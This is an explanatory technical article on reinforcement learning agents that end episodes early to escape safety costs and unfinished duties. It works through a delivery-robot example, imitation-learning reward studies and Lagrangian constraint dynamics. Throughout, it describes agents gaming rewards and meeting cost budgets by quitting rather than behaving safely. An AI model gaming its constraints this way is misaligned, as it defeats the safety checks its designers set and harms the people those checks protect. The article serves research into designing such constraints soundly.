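# Early Episode Termination as a Way for Reinforcement Learning Agents to Escape Safety Costs and Unfinished Duties

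## Episodes, costs and duties: what an agent is charged for and when the charging stops

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. Everything outside the program is the environment, which for a robot includes its motors and joints as well as the floor. Researchers have trained game players, walking robots and vehicle controllers this way, mostly in simulation, where mistakes harm nobody. Training is usually divided into episodes. In each one, the agent starts from some initial situation and acts until the episode ends, then the software resets the environment for the next episode. An episode's score covers what happened between its start and its end.

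Suppose a delivery robot in an office building earns reward as it works and incurs a cost on every step it spends too close to a person. Its episode ends when it docks at its charging station, when it falls over, or after 1,000 steps. It has also opened a fire door to get through, and must close it again. If the robot is trained in the usual way, it may end the episode because neither further costs nor the unfinished duty will count against it afterward, even though the hazard or the open door remains.

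The robot can exploit this loophole without any cunning, because a learning algorithm makes behaviour more frequent when it scores well. If docking early or a fall that ends the episode scores well, the robot will learn to do it more often. The score depends on numbers the designer chose, quite possibly without much thought about how the episode ends.

### Reward, return and policy

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent chooses an action based on its current state, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and the action, so the state has to include everything about the past that affects the future. For the delivery robot, that means its position, its load, the positions of people nearby, and whether the fire door is open. A policy is a rule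 that gives the probability of each action in every state, and the agent learns by changing its policy.

What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones usually counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps later counts for about 37 per cent of its value. Discounting also keeps endless sums finite. When γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, and a penalty of 1 on every step adds up to −100. With γ = 1, the sum is guaranteed to be finite only if the episode is sure to end. Because outcomes are partly random, the agent maximises the expected return, which is an average over everything that might happen under its policy.

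### The zero after the end

Some tasks end, as a game of chess does, while others, such as regulating the temperature of a chemical vat, go on indefinitely. To cover both with one formula, theorists add an imaginary state that every finished episode enters. *A Notation for Markov Decision Processes* (2015) gives the standard definition, in which the only action available in this terminal absorbing state leads back to the same state and yields a reward of zero. If a robot receives rewards of 1, 1 and 1 and then docks, it receives 0 at every later step, so its undiscounted return is 3 whether one adds up three terms or infinitely many.

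The convention covers costs as well as rewards. In *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018), a mathematical study of decision processes with several criteria, the reward is a list of numbers, one for each criterion. All of them are zero in the absorbing state, which the paper calls "fictitious". If one of the numbers measures unsafe behaviour, its total stops changing when the episode ends.

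Entering zero for everything after docking is acceptable as bookkeeping, but the designer's other numbers on the same scale stand for things that are good or bad in the world. On that scale, the zero means treating whatever happens afterwards as if it didn't matter. If someone trips over the robot, or smoke comes through the fire door, that counts as no worse than an uneventful evening. This is correct for chess, because the game ends at checkmate. It is also correct in a simulator, but because the world is reset. *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) describes an agent that reaches the absorbing state as being, in practice, "teleported" to a start state for another episode. A simulated robot that fell over is upright again, and the simulated door is shut. In a real building, somebody has to pick the robot up and notice the door, and the robot's return doesn't include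 their trouble.

Zero is not a neutral value either. In an example from the same paper, an agent receives a reward of −1 for each step along a short chain of states until it steps right from the third state, which ends the episode. The agent hurries to the end because zero is better than −1, and the designer intends this. An agent would have the same incentive to reach an ending that nobody wanted if the rewards ahead were bad enough.

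Designers can put another number in place of the zero, and some have. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) treats the end as an absorbing state with a reward r_term of its own, received on every step for ever, so that the value of having ended is

V_term = r_term / (1 − γ).

With r_term = −1 and γ = 0.99, ending the episode has a value of −100; the usual convention sets r_term = 0. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) likewise adds an absorbing state for episodes that break a safety constraint and lets the designer set its reward. Most designers never change this reward. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, which documents part of a widely used software interface between agents and environments, gives the default value of a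 terminal state as 0.

### The ways an episode can end

An exit is any way an episode can end. Four kinds of exit cover most designs, and they differ in how much control the agent has over them.

| Exit | For the delivery robot | Can the agent bring it about? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | It docks with its deliveries done | Yes, if it is able to do the task |
| Failure state | It falls over | Yes, and with little skill |
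| Stop action | It docks with work still outstanding | Yes, whenever it can reach the dock |
| Timeout | Step 1,000 arrives | No, but it can wait for it |

Docking appears twice because the rule that ends the episode checks only whether the robot has docked. The designer meant the robot to dock after finishing its round, but unless the rules tie docking to a finished round, the robot can also end the episode early by docking.

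Failure has a separate row because it is so easy to cause. An agent needs long training to deliver parcels, but an untrained walking robot falls over almost at once. Episodes therefore end in failure early and often, giving the agent plenty of experience of what is added to its score afterwards, which is zero by default.

Software makers distinguish timeouts from other endings. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* uses *termination* for endings that are part of the task, such as success, failure or a fall, and *truncation* for endings imposed from outside, usually by a step limit. Whether the agent's objective includes what would have happened after a timeout is a design choice. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) observe that researchers commonly treat a timeout, like other endings, as entry into an absorbing state with zero reward,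 and that when the time limit is part of the task, the agent's objective excludes anything after it.

Whether an agent can exploit the end of an episode depends on whether its own behaviour can cause the ending and on what the score includes afterwards. The distinction between termination and truncation does not settle this. The Farama Foundation also counts a robot going out of bounds as a truncation, because the boundary lies outside the task itself, but the robot can drive across it at any time.

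A designer can also leave out a way for the episode to end early, or penalize the agent for using it. *CRAX*, a set of simulated safety tasks by Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), does both. In its Goal task, an agent steers past hazards toward target regions, and the task continues after each success. In its Pathway task, a walking figure has to keep its feet out of danger zones and incurs a terminal cost if it falls.

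### Safety costs and the cost budget

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei propose tracking unsafe behaviour in a separate signal, the cost, and setting a limit on it. The alternative is to express safety through the reward alone, by deducting from it whenever the delivery robot comes too close to a person. They argue against this because a designer can't calculate the right deduction from a statement of how safe the robot should be, and can find it only by training. If the deduction is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. In Safety Gym, their collection of simulated robots that navigate among hazard zones, fragile vases and moving obstacles, the default cost is 1 on any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise.

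The result is a constrained Markov decision process. In the form that Ray and colleagues use, the agent has to

maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d.

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t, each sum runs over the steps of one episode, E is the average over the episodes that the policy produces, and d is the cost budget. If the delivery robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step too close to a person, then d = 25 allows an average of 25 such steps per episode. A policy that takes 50 such steps in half its episodes and none in the other half is therefore within the budget.

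Cost limits can be defined in several ways. Tomilin and colleagues define the total cost with discounting and require it to stay within the budget from every starting state, but in their tests they measure the undiscounted sum and count a policy as safe if its cost, averaged over 128 episodes, stays below 25. Where there are several kinds of harm, each can have its own cost and limit, as in the general definition in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025). Researchers have also studied limits on the probability of a high total, and limits that apply state by state. A limit on the expected total per episode is by far the most common in practice, and it matters most for early endings because the total is summed over however many steps the episode lasts.

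Many algorithms enforce the budget with a penalty. The Lagrangian method, which Ray and colleagues tested, subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and adjusts λ during training, raising it when the agent exceeds its budget and lowering it when the agent is under budget. While λ is above zero, the penalty on each unsafe step works much like an ordinary negative reward, and it stops when the episode ends, like the rest of the reward.

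The amount of reward an agent gives up to stay within its budget varies widely. Tomilin and colleagues show one episode of the Goal task under two policies. The policy trained without regard to cost ran straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals. The other, whose training switched to reducing cost whenever cost exceeded the threshold, avoided most of the hazards and still reached 31. The loss of reward was larger across the eighteen constrained tasks of Safety Gym, where the Lagrangian version of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, cut the average cost above budget to under 3 per cent of the unconstrained version's, but earned only 24 per cent of its reward. An agent that loses three quarters of its reward by behaving safely would benefit greatly from a way to meet the budget that gave up less reward.

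### Prohibitions and duties

A per-step cost suits a requirement like "do not crowd people", which the robot breaks by doing something at a particular moment. But the robot breaks a requirement like "close the fire door" by failing to do something, and the failure may not show until later.

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) simulate agents that learn the social rules of a small community by watching its members. These rules include both prohibitions and obligations. A prohibition forbids the effects of certain actions at all times; for example, agents must not empty the apple orchard. An obligation, or duty, has a condition that triggers it, a condition that discharges it and a time limit between the two. For instance, an agent in the cleaner's role that finds the river more than 30 per cent polluted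 must clean it within the next 20 steps.

Oldenburg and Tan remark that the distinction is not fundamental, since one can rewrite either kind as the other by negating the effects. They are right logically, because "close the door within 50 steps" forbids exactly what "do not leave the door open for more than 50 steps" forbids. But the rewriting does not change when a breach occurs. When the robot brushes past a person, a cost function that looks only at that step can detect it. When the robot rolls away from the open fire door, there is no breach to detect yet, because it may come back. The omission becomes a breach only when the time allowed runs out. Until then the duty is pending, meaning that something has triggered it and the robot has neither discharged nor violated it.

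Opening the door triggers the delivery robot's duty to shut it, and shutting the door fulfills that duty. Docking, a fall or reaching step 1,000 may end the episode before the time allowed for shutting the door runs out.

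## When ending the episode scores better than continuing

Whether training pushes the delivery robot toward an early ending depends on two numbers. One, K, is what the robot gets for ending the episode now: the terminal reward, plus whatever the designer credits after the end, which is zero by default. The other, V(s), is the continuation value, the return the robot can expect from its current state s if it carries on. Ending the episode pays when

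K > V(s).

The condition does not include the task. Unfinished deliveries affect it only if the designer has made K depend on them, and an open fire door affects it only if some future reward or cost depends on the door.

### The arithmetic of leaving

The continuation value is easy to calculate when the agent receives the same net reward m on every step and has n steps left:

V = m + γm + γ²m + … + γⁿ⁻¹m = m(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ).

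Without discounting, this is simply mn.

Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step it works, comes too close to somebody on 30 per cent of its steps, and loses 5 each time it does. Its average net reward per step is m = 1 − 5 × 0.3 = −0.5. With 100 steps left and no discounting, continuing yields −50 on average, so any exit with a terminal reward above −50 scores better. Docking and falling over both bring 0 by default. Even a fall with a penalty of −40 scores better than continuing.

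Discounting shrinks distant losses, which weakens the incentive to escape them. At γ = 0.99, the same 100 steps are worth about −31.7, so a penalty of −40 would now deter the fall, but one of −30 would not.

The distance to the exit also matters. If the dock is k steps away, the robot receives m for k more steps before the episode ends, so without discounting, heading for the dock beats staying when K > m(n − k). With the dock 20 steps away, the threshold for K rises from −50 to −40. Docking still scores better than staying, but the robot loses 10 on the way, which it would avoid by falling over on the spot. When all exits have the same terminal reward and every step has a negative reward, the nearest exit scores best.

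Whether quitting scores better depends on the sign of m, and therefore on the weight the designer gave to each cost. With a weight w, m = 1 − 0.3w, which is zero at w = 3.33. At a weight of 3, the remaining 100 steps are worth 10, so a robot that quits loses 10. Raising the weight to 3.5 makes those steps worth −5, so the robot scores 5 higher by quitting, even though neither it nor the building has changed. Algorithms that adjust the weight during training can move it past 3.33 without anyone deciding that they should.

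V(s) also depends on how well the robot behaves if it stays. Suppose it could learn to keep its distance from people and incur the cost on only 5 per cent of steps. At a weight of 5, m would be 0.75 and the remaining 100 steps would be worth 75, so quitting would score worse than staying. Quitting maximises the stated reward only if the corridors are so crowded that no policy gets the cost below 20 per cent of steps. But a learning algorithm can settle on quitting in either case, because it estimates V(s) from the robot's present behaviour. A half-trained robot that crowds people on 30 per cent of its steps loses 50 by staying. Once it has learned to fall over at the start, it gets little of the experience it needs to learn to keep its distance.

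### Adding a constant to every reward

Designers often add a fixed bonus to every step, for instance to encourage a walking robot to stay upright, or subtract a fixed penalty to make a robot hurry. Adding a constant c to each of T rewards changes the undiscounted return by cT. If episodes end only at a fixed time limit, T is the same for every policy, so every return changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the same.

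An agent that ends the episode early receives the added constant for fewer steps. At m = −0.5, a robot that works for 100 steps has a return of −50, and one that docks after 10 steps has a return of −5. Adding 1 to every reward changes these returns to 50 and 5, so the robot that docks early now has the lower return, even though neither robot's behavior has changed.

The ranking changes because the reward after termination stays at zero while every other reward changes by c. If the designer also added c to the absorbing state's reward, every policy's discounted return would rise by c/(1 − γ), regardless of episode length, and the ranking would stay the same. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also preserves the ranking, because zero times that number is still zero, so the reward after termination is scaled along with the rest.

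In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a version of this result for AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of a general reinforcement learner that no computer could run. They define death as the point after which the environment sends the agent no more observations or rewards. They show that, for an agent that maximises its return, death is equivalent to entering an absorbing state with a reward of zero, even though no one specified that reward.

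Martin and colleagues' theorems about seeking and avoiding death concern a variant of the agent that knows exactly how its environment works. If no reward is ever negative and some available action has a value above zero, this agent never takes an action that brings certain and immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Both results follow because death is worth 0, while the best alternative is worth more than 0 in the first case and every alternative is worth less than 0 in the second. Shifting rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best. Martin and colleagues suggest using this as a safety device, since an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so. They concede that such an agent would itself be dangerous, and warn that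 the agents people can actually build may behave differently from their idealised ones.

### Rewards learned from demonstrations

The best evidence about real learners comes from adversarial imitation learning, in which the reward is learned instead of written by hand. An expert, either a person or a trained program, demonstrates the task. A second program, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. It outputs D, the probability that a step came from the expert, and the agent earns more reward when D is higher. The best-known method of this kind is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL).

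Researchers have used several formulas to turn D into a reward. −log(1 − D) is always positive, log D is always negative, and their sum, log D − log(1 − D), can have either sign. All three rise with D, and when all episodes have the same length, each pushes the agent toward the expert's behaviour. But when the agent can end the episode, the sign matters, because the software counts all reward after the end as zero.

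Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) identified the problem in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* and illustrated it with a three-state task. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. Another agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. The discriminator gives the backward step a reward near zero, because the expert never took it. Under the always-positive formula, with logarithms to base 10, the step from 1 to 2 earns about 0.30 and the step to the goal about 0.48. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.77 and the detour a return of 1.06, so a perfect copy of the expert scores worse than an agent that doubles back. The expert's route would score better only if the step from 1 to 2 earned less than about 2 per cent of what the last step earns.

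Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, calculated how much discounting it would take to stop an agent from looping forever. They assume a perfect discriminator that gives R for the expert's action and zero for any other. The agent follows the expert until it is one step from the goal, then alternates between a wrong action and a right one. Taking the last step earns R and ends the episode, while looping earns γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + …, or γR/(1 − γ²), which is at least R when γ is 0.618 or more. At the usual γ of 0.99, the loop earns nearly 50R. They call this tendency to prolong the episode survival bias. The opposite is termination bias, where an agent whose rewards are always negative tends to end the episode as fast as it can.

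Kostrikov and colleagues showed how much an agent can learn from the sign of the reward alone. In the simulated task Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forward, and the episode ends if it falls. They used an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for everything, so the agent received the same positive reward on every step and no information about the expert. The agent still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and beat behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions by supervised learning.

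With the same positive reward, the agent failed completely in two tasks that it had to finish quickly. In one, it had to move a simulated robot arm to a block in as few frames as possible, and in the other it had to use the arm to push one block up against another. The agent had 600 human demonstrations to learn from and received the usual reward of zero after the episode ended.

Agents quit early under the reward formula that can be positive or negative. At the start of training, the agent imitates poorly and the discriminator easily distinguishes it from the expert, so D is low and most rewards are negative. According to Kostrikov and colleagues, agents at this stage commonly end the episode early to avoid further penalties instead of imitating the expert. They could have earned positive rewards later by imitating well, so they were responding to the value of continuing with their current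 behaviour.

### Replacing the zero

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* is also the name of the algorithm that Kostrikov and colleagues proposed as a remedy. It appends an absorbing state to the end of every finished episode, the expert's as well as the agent's, and marks it with an extra input so that the discriminator can recognise it. The discriminator then assigns that state a reward r(s_a), as it does for any other state. The return from the last step T becomes

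R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γr(s_a) + γ²r(s_a) + …

where the usual convention has only r(s_T, a_T). If the expert's episodes rarely end in a fall and the agent's often do, the agent no longer gets a guaranteed zero for falling. The infinite sum has a simple closed form, γr(s_a)/(1 − γ), but training was much less stable when they inserted that value directly, so they had the learning algorithm estimate it step by step. With this change the simulated arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations.

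In a much larger study, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks while varying over 50 design choices, including whether to use the learned absorbing state. In five of the tasks, an episode ends early if the robot falls over or drops the pen it is handling, so better behaviour tends to produce longer episodes. Without the absorbing state, the always-positive reward did much better than the others on these five tasks, and Orsini and colleagues conclude that much of its success came from the reward's bias rather than from imitation. With the absorbing state, that advantage disappeared, and the always-negative formula was only marginally worse than the best one when the demonstrations came from a trained program. Since the formula itself had not changed, most of its earlier handicap must have come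 from the zero reward assigned after an episode ends.

Wang and Li (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight reward formulas on six movement tasks, scaling the scores so that 1 is about the expert's level. The always-negative log D scored 0.02 or less on Ant, BipedalWalker, Hopper and Walker2d, where the always-positive formula scored between 0.97 and 1.10. The two formulas did about equally well on HalfCheetah and Reacher. The negative formula therefore failed on exactly the four tasks whose standard versions let the agent end an episode early by falling. In the standard versions of HalfCheetah and Reacher, every episode runs for a fixed number of steps.

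Wang and Li infer that survival bias may be less widespread than people had thought and that the bias caused by negative rewards is much more common. But the choice of tasks could explain this. In each of the six tasks, the agent either cannot end the episode or does well by staying on its feet, so survival bias does little harm.

Two other results in the same study show that the reward's sign does not fully explain performance. The formula that can take either sign also scored about zero on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, possibly because its rewards were negative early in training. The formula e^D, which is never less than 1, should have encouraged the agent to survive, yet it failed on Ant and reached only 0.56 on Hopper. Wang and Li suspect that it gives too much reward for unconvincing steps early in training.

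### A pair of tasks that differ only by a constant

A hopping robot can fail in many ways, so a poor score does not prove that the agent lacked an incentive to continue the episode. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) presents a set of very small diagnostic tasks, two of which, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, test only for bias about ending episodes. Each has three states and lasts at most 10 steps. The agent always moves from the first state to the second, where it can either go back or move to the third state, which ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−. The best policy in EarlyTerm+ is therefore to move between the first two states until time runs out, while in EarlyTerm− it is to end the episode as soon as possible.

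The two tasks are identical except that one subtracts 2 from every reward, so comparing them tests the constant-shift argument. An imitation learner is trained on demonstrations from an expert who either stays or leaves, without access to these rewards. An unbiased learner would copy either behavior.

Freire and colleagues ran three publicly available implementations of GAIL on both tasks, with 15 random seeds each. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+, where the expert stayed, and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, where the expert left early. The third did the reverse. All three implement the same published method, so a researcher who downloaded one would also have picked up a bias toward long or short episodes, probably without knowing it. A bias toward long episodes would have looked like skill at imitation if the researcher had tested the program only on walking robots.

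One failure on these tasks had a different cause. Freire and colleagues also tested an implementation of learning from human preferences, in which the program infers a reward from comparisons between pairs of short clips of behaviour. Its results ranged from expert level to no better than random, depending on the seed. The code compared clips of equal length and did not account for episodes that ended early. Every step in these tasks earns the same reward, so the clips always tied and the program learned nothing from comparing them. It kept its initial reward function, which was random. An agent that quit under this program did so because of that random reward, which the faulty comparison code left unchanged. The biased GAIL agents were doing well on the reward they received, but that reward was itself wrong.

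### Agents that take the nearest way out

In EarlyTerm−, the agent is right to end the episode early. Finding agents that do so when they should not requires tasks with both a good and a bad way to end the episode. Jena and colleagues used three such tasks, all small grid worlds. GoToDoor has four doors of different colours. Opening any of them ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open a red door and then a blue one, but the episode ends when the blue door opens, whether or not the red one is open. In DistShift, the agent must cross a room to a goal, and touching the lava near the walls also ends the episode. For comparison, they included two tasks, Empty and DoorKey, in which reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode early.

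They trained each kind of agent with three random seeds and recorded 20 episodes per seed. These are the proportions of episodes in which the agent succeeded:

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive, −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always negative, log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| The same negative number on every step | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
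| Learned reward for the absorbing state | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Either sign, log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The agents with always-positive rewards almost never finished, and their episodes ran until the time limit.

The clearest case of agents ending an episode to avoid penalties comes from those that received the same negative reward on every step. They had no demonstrations, and the reward carried no information about the task. In Empty, where reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode, these agents achieved a perfect score. In GoToDoor, Jena and colleagues report that the agent went to the nearest door to end the episode. They give its success rate as 25 per cent in the text, as expected with one red door in four, but as 38 per cent in the table. Going to the nearest door is optimal under this reward because any door ends the episode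 and the nearest one ends it soonest.

RedBlueDoors is closer to the delivery robot example because the agent has a task to complete before it ends the episode. With a constant penalty per step, the detour to the red door only increases the total penalty, so the best policy is to go straight to the blue door, and the success rate was zero. Training the discriminator on demonstrations raised the success rate to 0.83, because an agent that skipped the red door no longer resembled the expert.

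The learned absorbing-state reward did worse than plain negative rewards on all three tasks with a bad exit. Jena and colleagues explain that it gives the same reward for every kind of ending. If the expert's episodes all end at the red door, the discriminator learns that ending is expert-like, and an agent gets the same reward after opening the yellow door. But they tested their own version of the algorithm, which used a different learning method from the original and which they describe as slow to converge, so the figures may understate how well the original can perform.

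The formula they recommend can give positive or negative rewards. They argue that if a perfect discriminator gives R for each of the expert's actions and −R for any other, quitting early always scores less than finishing as the expert did, because the agent gives up a positive reward and receives a negative one. The formula had the best success rates in the table, but its lead over always-negative rewards in GoToDoor was only about 2 episodes in 60. The argument also holds only if the discriminator already rewards the right actions, and the same formula failed on three of the walking and hopping tasks that Wang and Li used.

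### Deaths that are not escapes

Repeated deaths do not necessarily mean that an agent has learned to end episodes early. In Pommerman, a game in which players place bombs and die if the flames reach them, many agents blow themselves up. *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (2019) traces these deaths to random exploration. An agent that moves at random after placing a bomb dies in the explosion with a probability of about 0.4. In the worst case, a narrow corridor, it survives only if it picks the single correct action on each of the 9 steps before the bomb goes off. These deaths bring the agent no advantage, and they slow or even prevent its learning to use bombs.

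*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) studies how a human supervisor could keep a learning agent from catastrophic actions, and it includes two further cases from the Atari game Road Runner. In one, the agent learned to get itself killed because dying let it replay Level 1 and earn more points there. The inequality K > V(s) holds here too, with K as the value of the replay, but the agent was not escaping a loss.

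In the other case, which looks much more like an escape, the agent died early because it failed to learn, even though it would have scored far better by staying alive. Saunders and colleagues penalized this agent for dying on Level 1. They set the penalty 15,000 points above the best score that unsupervised agents had achieved, so that no later gain could make a death worthwhile. At random times during training, the agent still got stuck with a policy that made it die quickly, and it received large negative rewards.

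## Cost budgets that a short episode satisfies

An episode's total cost is its average cost per step multiplied by its number of steps, so an agent can meet a budget on the total either by behaving more safely or by ending the episode sooner. A designer who allows a cost of 25 in an episode of 1,000 steps probably wants safer behaviour, but the constraint E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d does not require the episode to last 1,000 steps. An agent can therefore gain by ending the episode early even when every remaining step would earn it a positive reward, because those steps would take it over the budget.

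### Hurrying and then leaving

Suppose the delivery robot has a cost budget of 25 and a limit of 1,000 steps, with no discounting. It can hurry, which earns 1 per step but brings it too close to somebody on one step in ten, for an average cost of 0.1 per step. Or it can drive carefully, which earns 0.2 per step at no cost. Hurrying for the whole episode gives a return of 1,000 and a cost of 100, four times the budget. Driving carefully throughout gives a return of 200. If the robot hurries for 250 steps and then docks, it gets a return of 250 at a cost of 25, which meets the budget.

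If the robot must drive in one manner throughout an episode, hurrying and leaving is the best policy that meets the constraint, and an algorithm that finds it has correctly solved the stated problem. But this policy doesn't help the people in the corridors. If the robot starts a new episode whenever it docks, it completes four episodes in 1,000 steps and incurs a cost of 100, the same as if it had hurried without a break.

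Because the budget applies to an average over episodes, the robot does not have to leave at step 250 every time. It could hurry for all 1,000 steps in one episode out of four and dock immediately in the other three, with the same average return of 250 and average cost of 25. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, observed a similar trade between episodes in a simulated double-pendulum balancing task. Two standard constrained algorithms learned to pursue the task from some starting positions and to limit the safety cost from others. They met the constraint on average, but the cost varied widely from episode to episode.

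If the robot can change how it drives partway through an episode, and careful driving has no cost, leaving early is no longer the best policy. The robot could hurry for 250 steps and drive carefully for the other 750, earning 400 at a cost of 25. If careful driving cost 0.025 per step, a full episode of it would use up the whole budget and earn 200, or 8 units of reward per unit of cost. Hurrying earns 10 per unit of cost, so the robot would do best to use the whole budget on hurrying and then leave. In this example, leaving is optimal whenever careful driving costs more than 0.02 per step.

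A limit on the total cost per episode does suit some tasks. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use has to stay below its battery's capacity until it reaches a charging station. A short trip uses less energy, and the battery is full again at the start of the next one. Docking the robot doesn't reset its effects on the people in the corridor in the same way.

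### How a rising penalty leads to the exit

The Lagrangian method can arrive at the same policy through a series of small adjustments. It replaces the constrained problem with

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of E[Σ (rₜ − λcₜ)] + λd.

After each round of training, λ changes as follows:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(average total cost − d)),

where η is a step size. Take η = 0.01, and suppose that the robot has so far learned only to hurry and to dock.

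1. At λ = 0 the robot hurries for 1,000 steps and exceeds the budget by 75.
2. Each update therefore adds 0.75 to λ. The net reward per step, 1 − 0.1λ, shrinks but stays positive, so the robot continues to hurry.
3. The fourteenth update brings λ to 10.5 and the net reward to −0.05 per step. A full episode is now worth −50, while docking at the start is worth about 0, so the robot docks.
4. The robot is now 25 under budget, and λ falls by 0.25 per update. After three updates it is 9.75, and hurrying pays again.

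The robot then hurries for the full episode in one round, docks immediately in the next three, and repeats the cycle. Its average return is still 250 and its average cost is still 25. A neural network would change its behaviour more gradually and might settle on episodes of intermediate length. At λ = 10 the net reward per step is zero, so episodes of every length score the same.

A robot that had also learned to drive carefully would have switched to careful driving first. Careful driving scores better than hurrying once λ exceeds 8, which happens at the eleventh update. The robot in the example therefore had three updates to learn careful driving before docking scored better than hurrying. With η = 0.05, λ would exceed 10 after three updates in total.

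The rising penalty doesn't always change the agent's behaviour. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) tested a Lagrangian algorithm, TRPO-Lag, on small navigation tasks in which the best position lies inside a forbidden circle. On three of the four difficulty levels, the agent went straight through the circle and finished training with an average cost of 9 or more, against a limit of 5. The agent could not end episodes early to stay within the limit.

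### A cost estimate that drops to zero

Many constrained algorithms train a second value function, the cost critic, to predict future cost. Its training target is the cost just incurred plus the discounted prediction for the next state, c + γV_C(s′), except on a step that terminates the episode, where the target is c alone. For a robot that has hurried for 250 steps, the undiscounted prediction is 75 if it keeps hurrying and 0 if it docks.

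The critic's prediction is accurate because the algorithm counts no cost after the robot docks, so more training data will only confirm that ending the episode is the surest way to reduce the predicted cost. The low prediction may also spread to states near the exit, because neural networks give similar outputs for similar inputs. The critic would then predict a lower cost for a robot that has begun to topple than for one standing upright in a crowd.

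A separate reward critic also predicts zero after the episode ends, which normally makes ending early less attractive. In the example, docking at step 250 avoids a predicted cost of 75 but gives up a reward of 750, so docking scores better only when λ exceeds 10. But some algorithms, including one that Tomilin and colleagues tested, switch to reducing cost alone whenever the agent is over budget. Those updates don't count the reward that the agent would lose by leaving, so an immediate exit with a predicted cost of zero is at least as good as any other action.

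### What to limit instead

Designers can limit something other than the total cost of an episode, or change how they calculate that total. The table applies several such rules to the robot that hurries for 250 steps and docks, assuming it makes one delivery every 50 steps while hurrying. The limit of 1.25 per delivery is the budget of 25 divided by the 20 deliveries the robot could make in a full episode.

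| Rule | Robot's figure | Limit | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost per episode | 25 | 25 | Yes |
| Same, with the remaining budget added to the state | 25 | 25 | Yes |
| Cost per step | 0.1 | 0.025 | No |
| Cost per delivery | 5 | 1.25 | No |
| Total plus projected cost at the exit | 100 | 25 | No |
| Running total over four episodes, allowing 25 per episode | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| Running total over four episodes, allowing 0.025 per step | 100 | 25 | No |

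The designer can limit cost per step by requiring E[Σ (cₜ − 0.025)] ≤ 0. Each step then brings an allowance of 0.025, and a robot that leaves early gives up the allowances for later steps. Under the Lagrangian penalty, a careful step now has a net reward of 0.2 + 0.025λ, which is positive however high λ rises, so docking never scores better than driving carefully. The incentive to leave returns only if even the robot's safest driving costs more than 0.025 per step.

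The robot can still lower its average cost by standing idle. If it hurries for 250 steps and then stands in a corner for 750, it meets the limit and earns 250. People in the corridor still get the level of safety the designer specified. An average also does not show how the unsafe steps are distributed. Eckel and colleagues found that, on the hardest of their navigation tasks, two algorithms had the same cost per step during training, 0.11, but very different runs of consecutive unsafe steps. Their measure of the worst runs was 0.20 for one and 0.50 for the other in the last third of training. A designer could instead apply the limit to each step separately, but if the cost is always 0 or 1, this forbids unsafe steps altogether.

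In theoretical work, the usual form of this rule is a limit on the long-run average cost, which *ACPO* (2023), a paper on constrained policy optimisation, defines as

lim (1/N) E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_N₋₁] as N goes to infinity.

This formula closes the loophole only if the next episode's steps follow the last episode's. If the robot instead enters an absorbing state with zero cost, its long-run average cost falls to zero whatever it did before, so it can satisfy any limit by ending the episode.

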